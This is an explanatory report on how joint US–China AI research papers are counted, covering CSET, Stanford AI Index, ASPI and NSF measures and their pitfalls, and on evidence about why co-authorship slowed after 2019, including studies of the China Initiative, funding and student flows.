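# US–China co-authorship of AI research and its course since 2019

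## How joint US–China AI papers are counted

Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. The number of these papers grew fast until about 2019, then stalled or fell, depending on the database and the measure.

A joint paper is one that lists at least one author at a US institution and at least one at a Chinese institution. A claim that US–China collaboration in AI has declined could mean that the number of joint papers fell, that they fell as a share of each country's output, or that politics drove researchers apart. The share can fall even when the number does not, and neither figure is enough to determine whether politics drove researchers apart.

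Most of the public figures come from two organizations. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, maintains a very large collection of paper records and publishes country figures from it through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* put the United States and China far ahead of every other pair of countries, with 2.7 times as many joint papers in 2021 as the United Kingdom and China. That report and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* both took their joint-paper numbers from CSET, so any agreement with CSET's figures is not independent confirmation.

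### From a database to a country pair

The count starts with a publication database, a searchable record of papers with their authors, institutions and citations. CSET merges several of these databases. ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus*, the collection behind its current figures, holds more than 280 million articles from five sources: The Lens, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Papers with Code and the preprint repository arXiv. The same paper often appears in more than one source, so software merges duplicates by matching titles, abstracts, reference lists and identifiers. If the sources give different years for a paper, ETO uses the earliest, so a 2019 preprint that a journal published in 2021 is counted under 2019.

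Because 280 million abstracts are too many for people to read, CSET trained a language model on arXiv papers to identify those about AI. On arXiv, authors tag their own work by subject and editors correct the tags. CSET then applies the model to the title and abstract of every other paper since 2010 that has them in English. In effect, a paper counts as AI if arXiv would probably have filed it under AI. Other producers use different methods. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies on OpenAlex alone and uses a classifier that matches papers to a catalogue of 15,000 computer science topics.

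The third step assigns each paper to countries by the institutions its authors list, regardless of their nationality. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* gives the example of a professor from Chicago who moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. The papers from Texas still count as American, and the later ones count as Japanese. By the same rule, a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a former classmate at Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as a joint US–China paper, although both authors are Chinese. If the Stanford author then moves to a Chinese institution, the pair's next paper counts as purely Chinese. Some change in the count can therefore come from researchers moving, even if they keep working with the same people.

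The last step is to count country pairs. In ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, a paper with authors from New York University, Oxford and Peking University adds one to each of the US–UK, US–China and China–UK pairs. If the third university were Harvard instead of Peking, the paper would add one only to the US–UK pair, because each country counts once per paper. A paper from $k$ countries adds to $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the totals for all pairs sum to more than the number of international papers. ETO also drops any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year. This cannot affect the US–China total for AI as a whole, which is in the thousands, but it could remove some years from the data for a small field such as AI safety.

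### Full and fractional counting

The rule just described, called full counting, adds one to the pair's total for each joint paper, however many authors each country supplied. A paper with four American and four Chinese authors counts as one, and so does a paper with forty American authors and one Chinese author. This method is easy to understand and check, but it gives a paper with a token foreign co-author the same weight as an equal partnership.

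Fractional counting gives each joint paper a weight that depends on how many of its authors come from each country. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks research in strategic technologies, used it for an analysis on its commentary site, The Strategist, in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025). (The analysis covers 74 technologies, so it is not a series about AI alone.) ASPI took the method from Leydesdorff and Park (2016), in *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks*. Let paper $p$ have $n_p$ authors, of whom $n_{p,A}$ are in country $A$ and $n_{p,B}$ in country $B$. Leydesdorff and Park offer two formulas that fit ASPI's description of its weight $c_p$:

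$$c_p(A,B)=\frac{n_{p,A}\,n_{p,B}}{n_p^{2}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_p(A,B)=\frac{2\,n_{p,A}\,n_{p,B}}{n_p\,(n_p-1)}$$

The second formula gives the fraction of all possible pairs of authors on the paper that join someone in $A$ to someone in $B$. With one American and one Australian, the weight is 1. Adding three Germans makes ten pairs, only one of them US–Australian, so the weight drops to 0.1. The first formula gives 0.25 and 0.04 for the same two papers. Its advantage is that the weights of a single paper sum to exactly one if one also counts each author's link to themselves and to compatriots. Leydesdorff and Park were replying to *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016), which had proposed a different weighting, under which the weights for a toy set of three papers summed to seven.

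The second formula gives much higher levels of collaboration than the first but nearly the same trend over time, unless team sizes change sharply. The second weight is always $2n_p/(n_p-1)$ times the first, which is 2.5 for a five-author paper and close to 2 for a large team.

The choice between full and fractional counting matters more. If American and Chinese researchers keep writing the same number of joint papers but add more co-authors from Singapore and Britain, the full count stays flat while the fractional total falls. The fractional total may be the right measure for some purposes, but its fall would not mean that there were fewer joint papers.

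ASPI adds up the weights of a year's papers to get the weighted collaboration of the pair, and then divides by a measure of how much the two countries publish:

$$C(A,B)=\sum_p c_p(A,B) \qquad\qquad I(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{\sqrt{R_A\,R_B}}$$

Here $I$ is the collaboration intensity, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two countries' total research outputs. ASPI counts these outputs fractionally too. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors, then splits each author's share among the institutions they list. The square root of the product is the geometric mean, which ASPI prefers to the ordinary average because it keeps a country with a huge output from dominating the ratio.

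### The same papers on three measures

The measures can disagree by a wide margin, as an example with invented numbers shows. It uses simple counts in place of ASPI's weights.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 10,000 | 10,200 | +2% |
| Chinese AI papers | 100,000 | 150,000 | +50% |
| US AI papers | 60,000 | 66,000 | +10% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese output | 10% | 6.8% | −32% |
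| Joint papers as a share of US output | 16.7% | 15.5% | −7% |
| Collaboration intensity | 0.129 | 0.103 | −21% |

The intensity in the first year is 10,000 divided by about 77,460, the square root of 100,000 × 60,000. In the later year it is 10,200 divided by about 99,500.

The two countries wrote 200 more papers together than before, but joint work fell from one in ten Chinese papers to about one in fifteen. Its share of American papers changed little. The change in intensity was between the two, and joint papers would have had to rise 28%, to about 12,850, to hold intensity steady. That is a demanding standard because it requires joint work to keep pace with everything else the two countries publish. When China's domestic research expands quickly, intensity can fall without a single partnership ending. A falling share or intensity is therefore informative about how much the two research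 systems depend on each other, but it is weak evidence that anybody stopped collaborating.

The US National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, publishes a fourth measure. The foundation's statistical agency, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), calculates it from Scopus, a commercial publication database. NCSES's *AI index of collaboration, by region, country, or economy pairs* (2023) defines it as

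$$IC_{xy}=\frac{C_{xy}/C_x}{C_y/C_w}$$

where $IC_{xy}$ is the index for countries $x$ and $y$, $C_{xy}$ is the number of papers that the two wrote together in the field, $C_x$ and $C_y$ are the total international co-authorships of each country in that field, and $C_w$ is the total for the world. NCSES uses full counting. If the United States accounted for 40% of China's international co-authorships and for 25% of the world's, the index would be 1.6: China would work with Americans 1.6 times as much as the American presence in international research would lead one to expect.

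This index excludes purely domestic papers, so the 50% growth in Chinese output shown in the table would not change it if all the growth were domestic. The index falls when China finds other partners, such as Britain or Saudi Arabia, faster than the rest of the world does. It is the better measure of whether two countries favour each other, but a poor measure of how much they work together.

### Where the counts go wrong

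The least visible problem in counting joint papers is deciding which papers count as AI. The 2023 AI Index counted 496,010 AI publications for 2021, while the 2026 edition counted about 258,000 for 2024. The totals differ because the later edition uses another database, covers only English-language papers and counts AI only within computer science. The CSET classifier used for the earlier count also picks up AI papers in fields such as medicine and engineering. Joint US–China totals from the two methods are therefore not comparable. Narrower fields are even harder to define. When CSET researchers independently labelled 256 papers as AI safety or not, they agreed on 75% of them.

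CSET's collection is missing many Chinese-language papers. It used to include China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the main Chinese database of journals, which CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* searched with Chinese keyphrases. CSET has since lost access, which ETO attributes to Chinese policies. Joint papers are presumably almost all in English, so the gap should barely affect their number, but it greatly reduces the totals used to calculate their share. The 2022 AI Index, which covered only English-language papers, reported 334,497 AI publications for 2021 and about 9,660 joint US–China papers. A year later, after Chinese-language papers were added and more records had arrived, the figures for 2021 were 496,010 and about 10,470. The joint count rose 8%, but joint papers fell from 2.9% to 2.1% of the world's AI papers because the recorded total rose much more.

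In the 2026 AI Index, 39.3% of all AI publications for 2024 had no known country, a jump that Stanford HAI thinks probably reflects changes in the records. If the gaps affected whole papers at random, the count of joint papers would fall by 39%, but their share of papers with a known country would stay the same. If the gaps affect single authors, the share is distorted too, because a joint paper missing its Chinese affiliation is counted as American. OpenAlex fills some gaps by inferring an author's country from their recent papers, which risks assigning the wrong country to anyone who has just moved. ETO uses its own software to match institutions to countries, but still has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its corpus.

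Indexing lag, the delay before papers enter a database, makes counts for the latest years too low. ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, and it flags such years in its data files. The 2023 AI Index stopped at 2021 for this reason. A chart of joint papers can therefore be expected to turn down in its last year or two even if nothing has changed. Lag distorts shares less, provided that joint papers enter the database about as fast as others. Revisions also change the counts for older years. ETO's *Country Activity Tracker* had a major data update in October 2025, so people who looked up the same year at different times may have different numbers.

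Authors with posts in both countries inflate the full count. Someone who lists both a US university and a Chinese one can produce a joint paper alone. ASPI's method gives each country half of that author's credit when it adds up national output, but a simple pair count has no such correction. If fewer researchers hold or list two posts, the number of joint papers drops even where the work goes on as before.

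In datasets that count Hong Kong separately from China, a paper by Stanford and the University of Hong Kong is not a US–China paper. ETO treats any place with its own code in the international standard for country names as a country, and Hong Kong has one. CSET's figures in the 2023 AI Index also separate territories from countries, and the 2026 edition lists Hong Kong apart from China. The separation matters because, in the 2026 edition, Hong Kong institutions had authors on 15 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, compared with 41 for China.

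## What publication databases show before and after 2019

### Growth up to 2021

Stanford HAI's 2022 report counted about 9,660 joint US–China AI papers for 2021, five times as many as in 2010. The world's output of AI papers only doubled over the same period, so joint papers rose from about 1.2% to 2.9% of the total.

The United Kingdom and China had the second-most joint papers in 2021, with 3,560, followed by the United States and the United Kingdom with 3,340. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), the article that announced the report, mistakenly attributes the 3,560 papers to the US–UK pair.

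### A peak that later data removed

Accounts of the 2022 report differ on when the decline began. Stanford HAI's article put the peak in 2019. The South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* (2022) described a fall from more than 10,000 joint papers in 2020 to 9,660 in 2021. The report's discussion of collaboration gives no peak year. Both accounts can be right if the count peaked in 2019, fell slightly in 2020 but stayed above 10,000, and fell again in 2021.

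The newspaper's headline tied the drop to the "tech war", but Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist who co-chaired the AI Index steering committee, thought it unclear whether the cause was a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change, Stanford HAI reported. Joint papers between most other countries had also declined slightly, which is hard to attribute to US–China relations.

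The dip no longer appeared a year later in Stanford HAI's 2023 report, which counted about 10,470 joint papers for 2021, up 2.1% from 2020. That implies about 10,250 for 2020. Stanford HAI called this the smallest annual growth since 2010. If that is correct, the count grew by at least 2.1% in every earlier year in that period, and the 2019 figure was at most about 10,040. The revised data therefore show no peak in 2019, and joint papers were still increasing slowly when the series ended.

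Indexing lag probably explains much of the revision. The count for 2021 rose by 8% between the two reports. The count for 2020 rose by at most 2.5%, if the South China Morning Post's figure is right, and the count for 2019 can hardly have risen at all. Late-arriving papers would produce this pattern, with the largest corrections in the latest years. Other counts for 2021 rose as well, most of them by more:

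| AI papers from 2021 | 2022 report | 2023 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China | 9,660 | 10,470 | +8% |
| UK–China | 3,560 | 4,130 | +16% |
| US–UK | 3,340 | 4,040 | +21% |
| US–Germany | 2,440 | 3,420 | +40% |
| US–Australia | 2,160 | 2,610 | +21% |
| China–Australia | 2,630 | 2,800 | +6% |
| All conference papers | 71,920 | 85,090 | +18% |

These revisions make it risky to compare headline figures across editions. The US–China pair had 2.7 times as many papers as the UK–China pair in the 2022 report and 2.5 times as many in the 2023 report. Both ratios are for 2021, so the difference does not show a shrinking lead.

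Lag cannot be the whole explanation, however. The reported growth since 2010 fell from "five times" in the first report to "roughly four times" in the second. Even allowing for rounding, this means the count for 2010 also rose, to perhaps 2,600, and few papers take more than a decade to reach a database. CSET must also have changed its records or how it identifies AI papers. Stanford HAI described only one change, the addition of Chinese-language papers, which should have added few joint papers.

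ETO found a similar rise of about 3% from 2020 to 2021 in its Country Activity Tracker, which draws on the same CSET records.

A rise of 2% or 3% was still small for a field growing as fast as AI. The number of AI journal articles, by far the largest category of AI papers, rose 14.8% in the same year, according to Stanford HAI. Joint papers therefore almost certainly fell as a share of all AI papers in 2021, although their number rose. (Conference papers went the other way: by 2021 their worldwide total was 20% below its 2019 peak, which may have held back joint papers for reasons that had nothing to do with China.)

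### Totals that cannot be merged

The AI Index does not establish how US–China co-authorship changed after 2021. The 2023 edition's data end in that year, and the publications section of the 2026 edition has no series for country pairs. ETO's tracker covers later years and was last updated on December 11, 2025. By ETO's own rule of thumb, its counts for 2024 and 2025 may be materially incomplete, so 2023 is the last year that can safely be compared with 2019.

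Two often-quoted totals cannot replace a yearly series. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) cited ETO's figure of more than 46,000 joint AI papers in the past decade. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) counted 13,631 for 2003 to 2022, less than a third as many over a period twice as long.

The figures differ mainly because the two sources define an AI paper differently. The National Science Board counted papers from journals and conference proceedings that Scopus classifies as AI venues. This excludes preprints, as well as AI papers in medical journals that Scopus doesn't also classify under AI. CSET's classifier can pick up both. The periods also differ. More than a third of the Scopus period falls before 2010, when there were few joint papers.

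ETO's total is inconsistent with the AI Index, although both come from CSET. The 2023 report's figures for 2020 and 2021 add up to about 20,700 papers. That would leave some 25,000 for the other eight years of the decade, or about 3,200 a year, which is far too few if the count was already near 10,000 in 2019. The most likely explanation is that ETO's sources or its definition of AI had become narrower by 2025. Comparing ETO's average of 4,600 papers a year with Stanford HAI's 10,470 for 2021 would therefore wrongly suggest a collapse.

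Using Scopus data, the National Science Board counted 133,601 AI papers with US authors and 274,096 with Chinese authors over the two decades. Joint papers made up about 10% of the American total and 5% of the Chinese total. For 2021 alone, Stanford HAI's figures give only upper limits. The United States had about 44,100 journal and conference papers in AI that year and China about 139,000, so joint papers were at most 24% of American output and 7.5% of Chinese output. The true shares were lower, because the joint count also includes preprints and books, which the two national totals leave out. Both datasets suggest that American AI research involves Chinese partners more often than Chinese research involves American ones, but neither shows how the shares changed from year to year.

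### The fall in ASPI's data

The clearest evidence of a fall after 2019 comes from ASPI's analysis in The Strategist. ASPI ran its own searches of Web of Science, a commercial publication database, and collected more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies. The weighted volume of US–China collaboration grew for decades, peaked in 2019 and then declined, though the United States remained China's largest research partner.

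ASPI also found that the share of China's international collaborations involving US scientists fell from nearly half in 2016 to just over a quarter by the time of its analysis in 2025. The share could fall this much without any drop in joint work. If it went from 48% to 26%, for example, the amount of US–China work would have stayed the same if China's total international collaborations grew by 85%. Some of this growth did happen, as China built ties with other partners. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to eighth place among China's most intensive partners between 2005 and 2024, and Italy's collaboration with China also deepened.

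The other result is that US–China collaboration intensity is "drifting back to 2005 levels". Intensity is joint work divided by the geometric mean of the two countries' outputs, so a return to the 2005 level would not mean a return to the 2005 amount of joint work. ASPI's dataset has five times as many papers for 2024 as for 2005, and China's share of the world total rose from 13% to nearly 40%, so Chinese output grew about fifteenfold. Even if US output had not grown at all, the same intensity as in 2005 would mean almost four times as much joint work (the square root of 15 is 3.9), and the multiple would be higher if US output grew.

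It is unclear how much of this decline applies to AI. The 74 technologies include fields as far from AI as nanomaterials, and a steep fall in some of them could hide stability or growth in AI. ASPI's fractional counts can also fall while the number of joint papers holds steady. ASPI's data are therefore good evidence that US–China work in advanced technology has declined since 2019, but weaker evidence that the number of joint AI papers has fallen.

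*China's research ties weaken as UK, Germany and the US expand cross-border* (Chuang, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers appeared to be moving away from international collaboration, while the UK, Germany and the US had steadily expanded it. The report covers research as a whole, but if the same is true of AI, some of the fall in the American share of Chinese research reflects a general decline in collaboration with foreign partners.

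### AI and the fall across all sciences

The decline is easier to see in science as a whole. Japanese government analysts found that joint US–China papers in all fields fell 5% in 2021, which Nikkei Asia reported as the first drop in 28 years. International papers overall rose 7% that year. ETO responded by citing the 3% rise in its own AI data as a sign that AI was an exception.

ETO was right about the number of papers, though the Japanese analysts used data from Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, and ETO used CSET's merged collection. AI looks much less exceptional when measured by shares. In all sciences, joint papers fell about 11% relative to international papers (0.95 divided by 1.07 is 0.89). In AI, joint papers rose 2.1% while journal articles rose 14.8%, which is also a relative fall of about 11%. The match is partly luck, since the first comparison is with international papers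 and the second is with all AI journal articles. Still, AI's rapid growth may be the main reason that its joint papers did not fall in 2021.

Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, examined a longer period, with OpenAlex data on 19 broad disciplines. They defined the distance between two countries as

$$D(X,Y)=1-\frac{|S_X\cap S_Y|}{|S_X\cup S_Y|}$$

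where $S_X$ and $S_Y$ are the sets of papers with authors in countries $X$ and $Y$. The fraction is the number of joint papers divided by the number of papers that involve either country. If the two countries wrote every paper together, the distance would be zero, and if they wrote none together, it would be one.

Kitajima and Okamura also tracked individual researchers by the institutions listed on their papers. A researcher who lists a Chinese university one year and only an American one the next counts as a flow of knowledge from China to the United States. A researcher who lists both in both years counts as a flow in each direction. Both methods show that the two countries converged rapidly for decades and recently began to diverge.

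The distance measures share, so it responds to growth in domestic research. In the invented example from the previous section, the fraction falls from 6.7% to 5.0%, and the countries appear to move apart. The researcher-based results are useful here because they start from people's affiliations and do not count joint papers. They could still reflect fewer people moving between the countries or holding posts in both, even if the rest are as willing to work together as before.

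### International work at the leading AI conferences

Totals of hundreds of thousands of papers count obscure work the same as the papers most researchers read. The leading conferences are a more selective sample, and China's presence there has grown quickly. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to an analysis by AI World, a tool that maps the AI industry, cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The analysis compares national output and does not measure how many papers the two countries wrote together.

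*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines international co-authorship in 106,622 papers from 13 such conferences, covering 2000 to mid-2024. It uses author affiliations from OpenAlex and divides the papers into five subfields and five-year periods. In machine learning, the share of papers with authors from more than one country fell sharply in 2020–2024. Li and colleagues speculated that worsening US–China relations were partly responsible, but later in the paper they treated this as confirmed.

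The main evidence cited for a fall is that US–China work made up only about 8% of international collaboration in machine learning in 2020–2024, compared with about 12.4% across the five subfields. But this breakdown is given only for the latest period, and the level may have been just as low in 2015–2019. Stanford HAI's 2.1% rise in joint papers is also cited as support, but it means that joint papers were still growing, only more slowly.

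A purely US–China explanation is also unlikely on arithmetic grounds. Suppose that the international share in machine learning had halved and that only US–China work had changed. All other international work, now 92% of the reduced total, would have been 46% of the original total. US–China papers would have made up the other 54%, more than four times their current share across the five subfields. A smaller fall would require a lower starting share, but a sharp one must have involved many other countries.

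Other subfields did not follow the same course. In 2020–2024, international papers rose to 40% of the total in computer vision and 38% in web and information retrieval. US–China work made up about 15% of international collaboration in web and information retrieval, the highest proportion of any subfield. If political tension were the main cause, international work would probably not have kept growing where the two countries work together most.

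Li and colleagues also measured the share of co-author pairs who work in different countries. By this measure, international collaboration has fallen in all five subfields, reaching 5% in machine learning in 2020–2024. They again suspected that US–China relations were responsible, but most subfields peaked in 2010–2014, when joint US–China papers were growing fast. Larger teams are a simpler explanation for at least some of the decline. If a paper has one foreign author, two of the three possible pairs (67%) cross a border when there are three authors, but only four of ten (40%) do when there are five. Average team size in the web and information retrieval subfield grew from 3.1 to 5.1 authors over the period, and teams in the other subfields grew too.

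Missing affiliations may explain some of the sharp drop in machine learning. The share of machine-learning papers with an author from industry also fell, to 11% in 2020–2024, while it rose in computer vision. Li and colleagues suggest that companies moved their research in-house, but a paper with no recorded institutions would count as neither international nor industrial, so missing data would lower both figures. Some data are missing. For example, their list of the most-cited machine-learning papers shows no institution for the 2019 paper on PyTorch, a widely used software library developed at Facebook. Testing this explanation would require counting the machine-learning papers without affiliations in each period, then comparing US–China papers before and after 2019 among those with complete records.

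## Why joint work slowed: evidence from researchers and policies

Several possible causes of the slowdown fall between 2018 and 2022. In 2018 the US State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' undisclosed foreign funding. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative the same year. Its stated target was economic espionage, but many of its cases involved academics who had not disclosed ties to China. The pandemic stopped most travel from early 2020, while China's own research kept growing. The Strategist noted that the downturn in technology collaboration coincided with the launch of the China Initiative, but a slowdown that began in 2019 or 2020 is consistent with several of these causes.

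### Comparing exposed researchers with others

A difference-in-differences design can separate some of them. It takes a group of researchers exposed to a policy and a similar group that was not, measures both before and after, and subtracts the second group's change from the first's:

$$\text{effect}=(\bar Y^{E}_{\text{after}}-\bar Y^{E}_{\text{before}})-(\bar Y^{U}_{\text{after}}-\bar Y^{U}_{\text{before}})$$

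Here $\bar Y^{E}$ is the average outcome for exposed researchers, such as papers per year, and $\bar Y^{U}$ is the average for unexposed ones. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general closure of laboratories, cancels out. The method assumes that the groups would have changed alike without the policy. Nobody can test that directly, but if the groups were already diverging before the policy, the assumption is probably false.

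Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, applied the design to the NIH investigations. Their exposed group was 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had published with foreign colleagues, but none in China. Average citations to papers were lower in 2019–2021 than in 2015–2018, by 62% in the exposed group and 58% in the comparison group, mostly because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. Relative to the comparison group, the exposed group's citations fell by about 9%, and only this gap can reflect the investigations. It came to 10.5% after adjustments for earlier productivity and Asian heritage. The number of papers fell much less, by 2.1% in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and by about 1% overall.

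The two groups had moved in parallel until the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The gap was no wider at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that caution spread well beyond the 214 scientists in the NIH cases disclosed by July 2021. Most of the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and some felt that they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners. Citations may have dropped because the papers became weaker or because other researchers became less willing to cite them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

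In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) made the comparison from the Chinese side and measured joint work directly. They followed 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on US co-authors and 17,858 who had relied on European ones. After 2018, the first group's output with Americans fell by about 7% relative to the second group's output with Europeans, and by about 14% in the most-cited 5% of journals. Both figures weight each paper by the foreign share of its authors. The study is the best evidence that US policy reduced joint work, but it does not isolate the effect of the China Initiative, because they use that name for all the US restrictions of 2018.

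The losses were mostly in new partnerships. The probability that an exposed researcher published with a new or recent US co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 24.5%, while the probability of publishing with a long-standing one rose by 1.5 points. A policy that discourages new partnerships but not old ones would reduce joint papers gradually, and its effect could keep growing for years. Exposed researchers found other co-authors outside the US, but these had weaker citation records, and citations to the exposed researchers' own work fell by about 6%.

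The American share of all Chinese publications fell by about 31% between 2017 and 2021, much more than 7%. Aghion and colleagues suggest that researchers with established American partners were better able to keep them, so the average researcher lost more. That may be right, but the overall figure has no comparison group, so some of the extra fall could have other causes.

### Hostility, funding and fear

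Tension may have mattered before any of the 2018 policies existed. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, measure changes from 2016, when hostile rhetoric about China rose during the US presidential campaign. They used the public CVs of 129,223 doctoral students in science and engineering, including computing. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme, relative to other students, and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the US published about 8% fewer papers than matched colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

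The decline was just as large among scientists with no professional ties to China. Chinese applications to two universities dropped at the one in a Republican-leaning state but not at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility did more than formal rules to keep people away. Their data end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain the decline. But they did not measure joint papers, which in AI kept increasing for years after 2016. Hostility could therefore explain the slowdown only if its effect was delayed, for example because students who stayed away would have become co-authors a few years later.

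Reduced funding may also have slowed joint work. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 US scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. From 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year and moved further from its usual topics. By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The losses were concentrated in areas that included engineering and computing.

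Grant records do not show whether agencies rejected more proposals or scientists submitted fewer. *Caught in the crossfire*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues, suggests that at least some scientists held back from applying. It reports a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI), 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had considered leaving the US. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms and 65% thought their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

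These percentages may be too high if worried scientists were more likely to answer the online questionnaire. The survey also has no earlier round or comparison group, so it cannot measure how much the policies changed behaviour. It is more useful for explaining the comparison studies' results, because it identifies a motive for avoiding Chinese partners that scientists could have without being investigated.

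### How far the results carry over to AI

None of these studies isolates AI. Jia and colleagues cover only the life sciences, where the NIH has far more influence than it has in AI. Aghion and colleagues include computer science among 16 fields, but the largest drops in publications were in areas such as materials science, energy and chemical engineering. They also judge quality partly by journal rank, a poor measure for AI because much of its leading work appears at conferences.

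The effect may be strong in AI. According to *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), computer scientists were the most likely of Xie and colleagues' respondents to feel insecure and unwelcome. Engineers and computer scientists were also more likely than others to avoid federal grants. But the effect could also be weaker in AI, because some of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed relied on laboratories and machines in China, whereas much AI research needs only shared code, data and computing power. The number of joint AI papers was also still rising slightly in 2021, when the number across all sciences fell. The direction of the effect is probably the same in AI, but there is no good basis for applying the 7% or 10.5% figures.

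### The pandemic, missing students and double posts

Pandemic travel limits cannot explain a gap that opened in 2019, but they may explain part of what followed. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, reasoned that the pandemic should have reduced China's joint work with Europe as well as with the US. In journals indexed by Web of Science, US–China papers fell from 2.71% of the world total in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021, a 13% relative drop. China–Europe papers kept gaining share, though more slowly in 2021. In computer science, too, the US–China share fell in 2021 while the China–Europe share rose. Wagner and Cai concluded that politics had mattered more than the pandemic.

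Their argument from timing is weaker. They date the drop to 2019, before the pandemic, but in their figures the US–China share of international papers rose until 2019 and first fell in 2020. Many papers published in 2020 must have been under way before the pandemic, so politics remains a plausible cause, though the dates alone don't prove that it was.

The comparison with Europe is also imperfect. Wagner and Cai suspect that most of the drop occurred because Chinese and Chinese American scholars in the US worked less with colleagues in China. If US–China research depends more on students and visitors than China–Europe research does, closed borders would reduce it more even without political tension. In 2020, visas for Chinese students fell to 10% of their pre-pandemic level.

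Flynn and colleagues estimate that political tensions kept about 5,760 Chinese students out of US science and engineering doctoral programs between 2016 and 2019, equal to a sixth of the 34,510 enrolled in 2015. This is a rough extrapolation from people who post their CVs online, a group that tends to publish more than average.

More scientists of Chinese descent were also leaving the US. Stanford SCCEI reports 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. If that increase is from 2018 to 2021, departures grew by about 20% a year, compared with about 7% a year before. The acceleration fits the political explanation, but China was also recruiting heavily, and these figures have no comparison group. The departures could increase joint papers if scientists who return to China keep writing with former US colleagues, or reduce them if those scientists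 had been the American partners of Chinese teams, because their papers with those teams would no longer be US–China collaborations.

The number of authors listing positions in both countries fell by more than 20% from 2019 to 2021, Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* in 2022. Prosecutors and the NIH were pursuing undisclosed Chinese positions at the time, so some researchers presumably gave theirs up or stopped listing them. If a fifth of joint papers had counted as joint only because of such authors (an invented figure), a 20% fall in those papers would have cut the total by 4%. But the fall in dual affiliations does not explain the results from the Chinese side, because Aghion and colleagues got very similar estimates when they excluded researchers who also had a US affiliation.

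### The growth of Chinese research

The remaining explanation is that Chinese output grew so fast that the joint share fell even though no partnerships ended. This must account for some of the fall. But growth at home should lower the share of all of China's foreign partnerships. Aghion and colleagues found that, weighted by authors, US collaborations fell from 3.5% of Chinese publications in 2017 to 2.4% in 2021, while European ones stayed at 2.4%. Unless European ties were strengthening for unrelated reasons, something specific to the US was reducing its share, though not necessarily the number of joint papers.

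In AI, the relative decline began long before the China Initiative. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed nearly two million AI papers from OpenAlex. For each year, it compared the number of US–China papers with the average in random networks where every country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total international collaborations. From 2000 to 2021 the number of joint papers rose, but it fell further and further below the random average, measured in standard deviations.

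The benchmark rises when either country collaborates more with others, so the widening shortfall may mean that China found new partners rather than that Americans withdrew. The divergence began in the 2000s, so it must have causes older than the China Initiative. But the earlier divergence doesn't explain why Chinese researchers with American partners fared worse after 2018 than those with European partners. That difference is the stronger evidence for a political effect.

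### Policy up to late 2026

The Justice Department formally ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, and replaced it with a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. Under the initiative, it had charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Jia and colleagues noted in 2024 that funding agencies were still investigating researchers and that university rules on working with China kept changing. *Pandora's Box* recounts that after six years of NIH investigations, Monica Bertagnolli, then the agency's director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. The publication data used by Jia and colleagues and by Aghion and colleagues end in 2021, so neither study can show whether joint work recovered after the initiative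 ended.

The two governments have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. They renewed it in December 2024 but narrowed it to basic research. The agreement covers cooperation between government bodies, and university researchers can write AI papers together without it.

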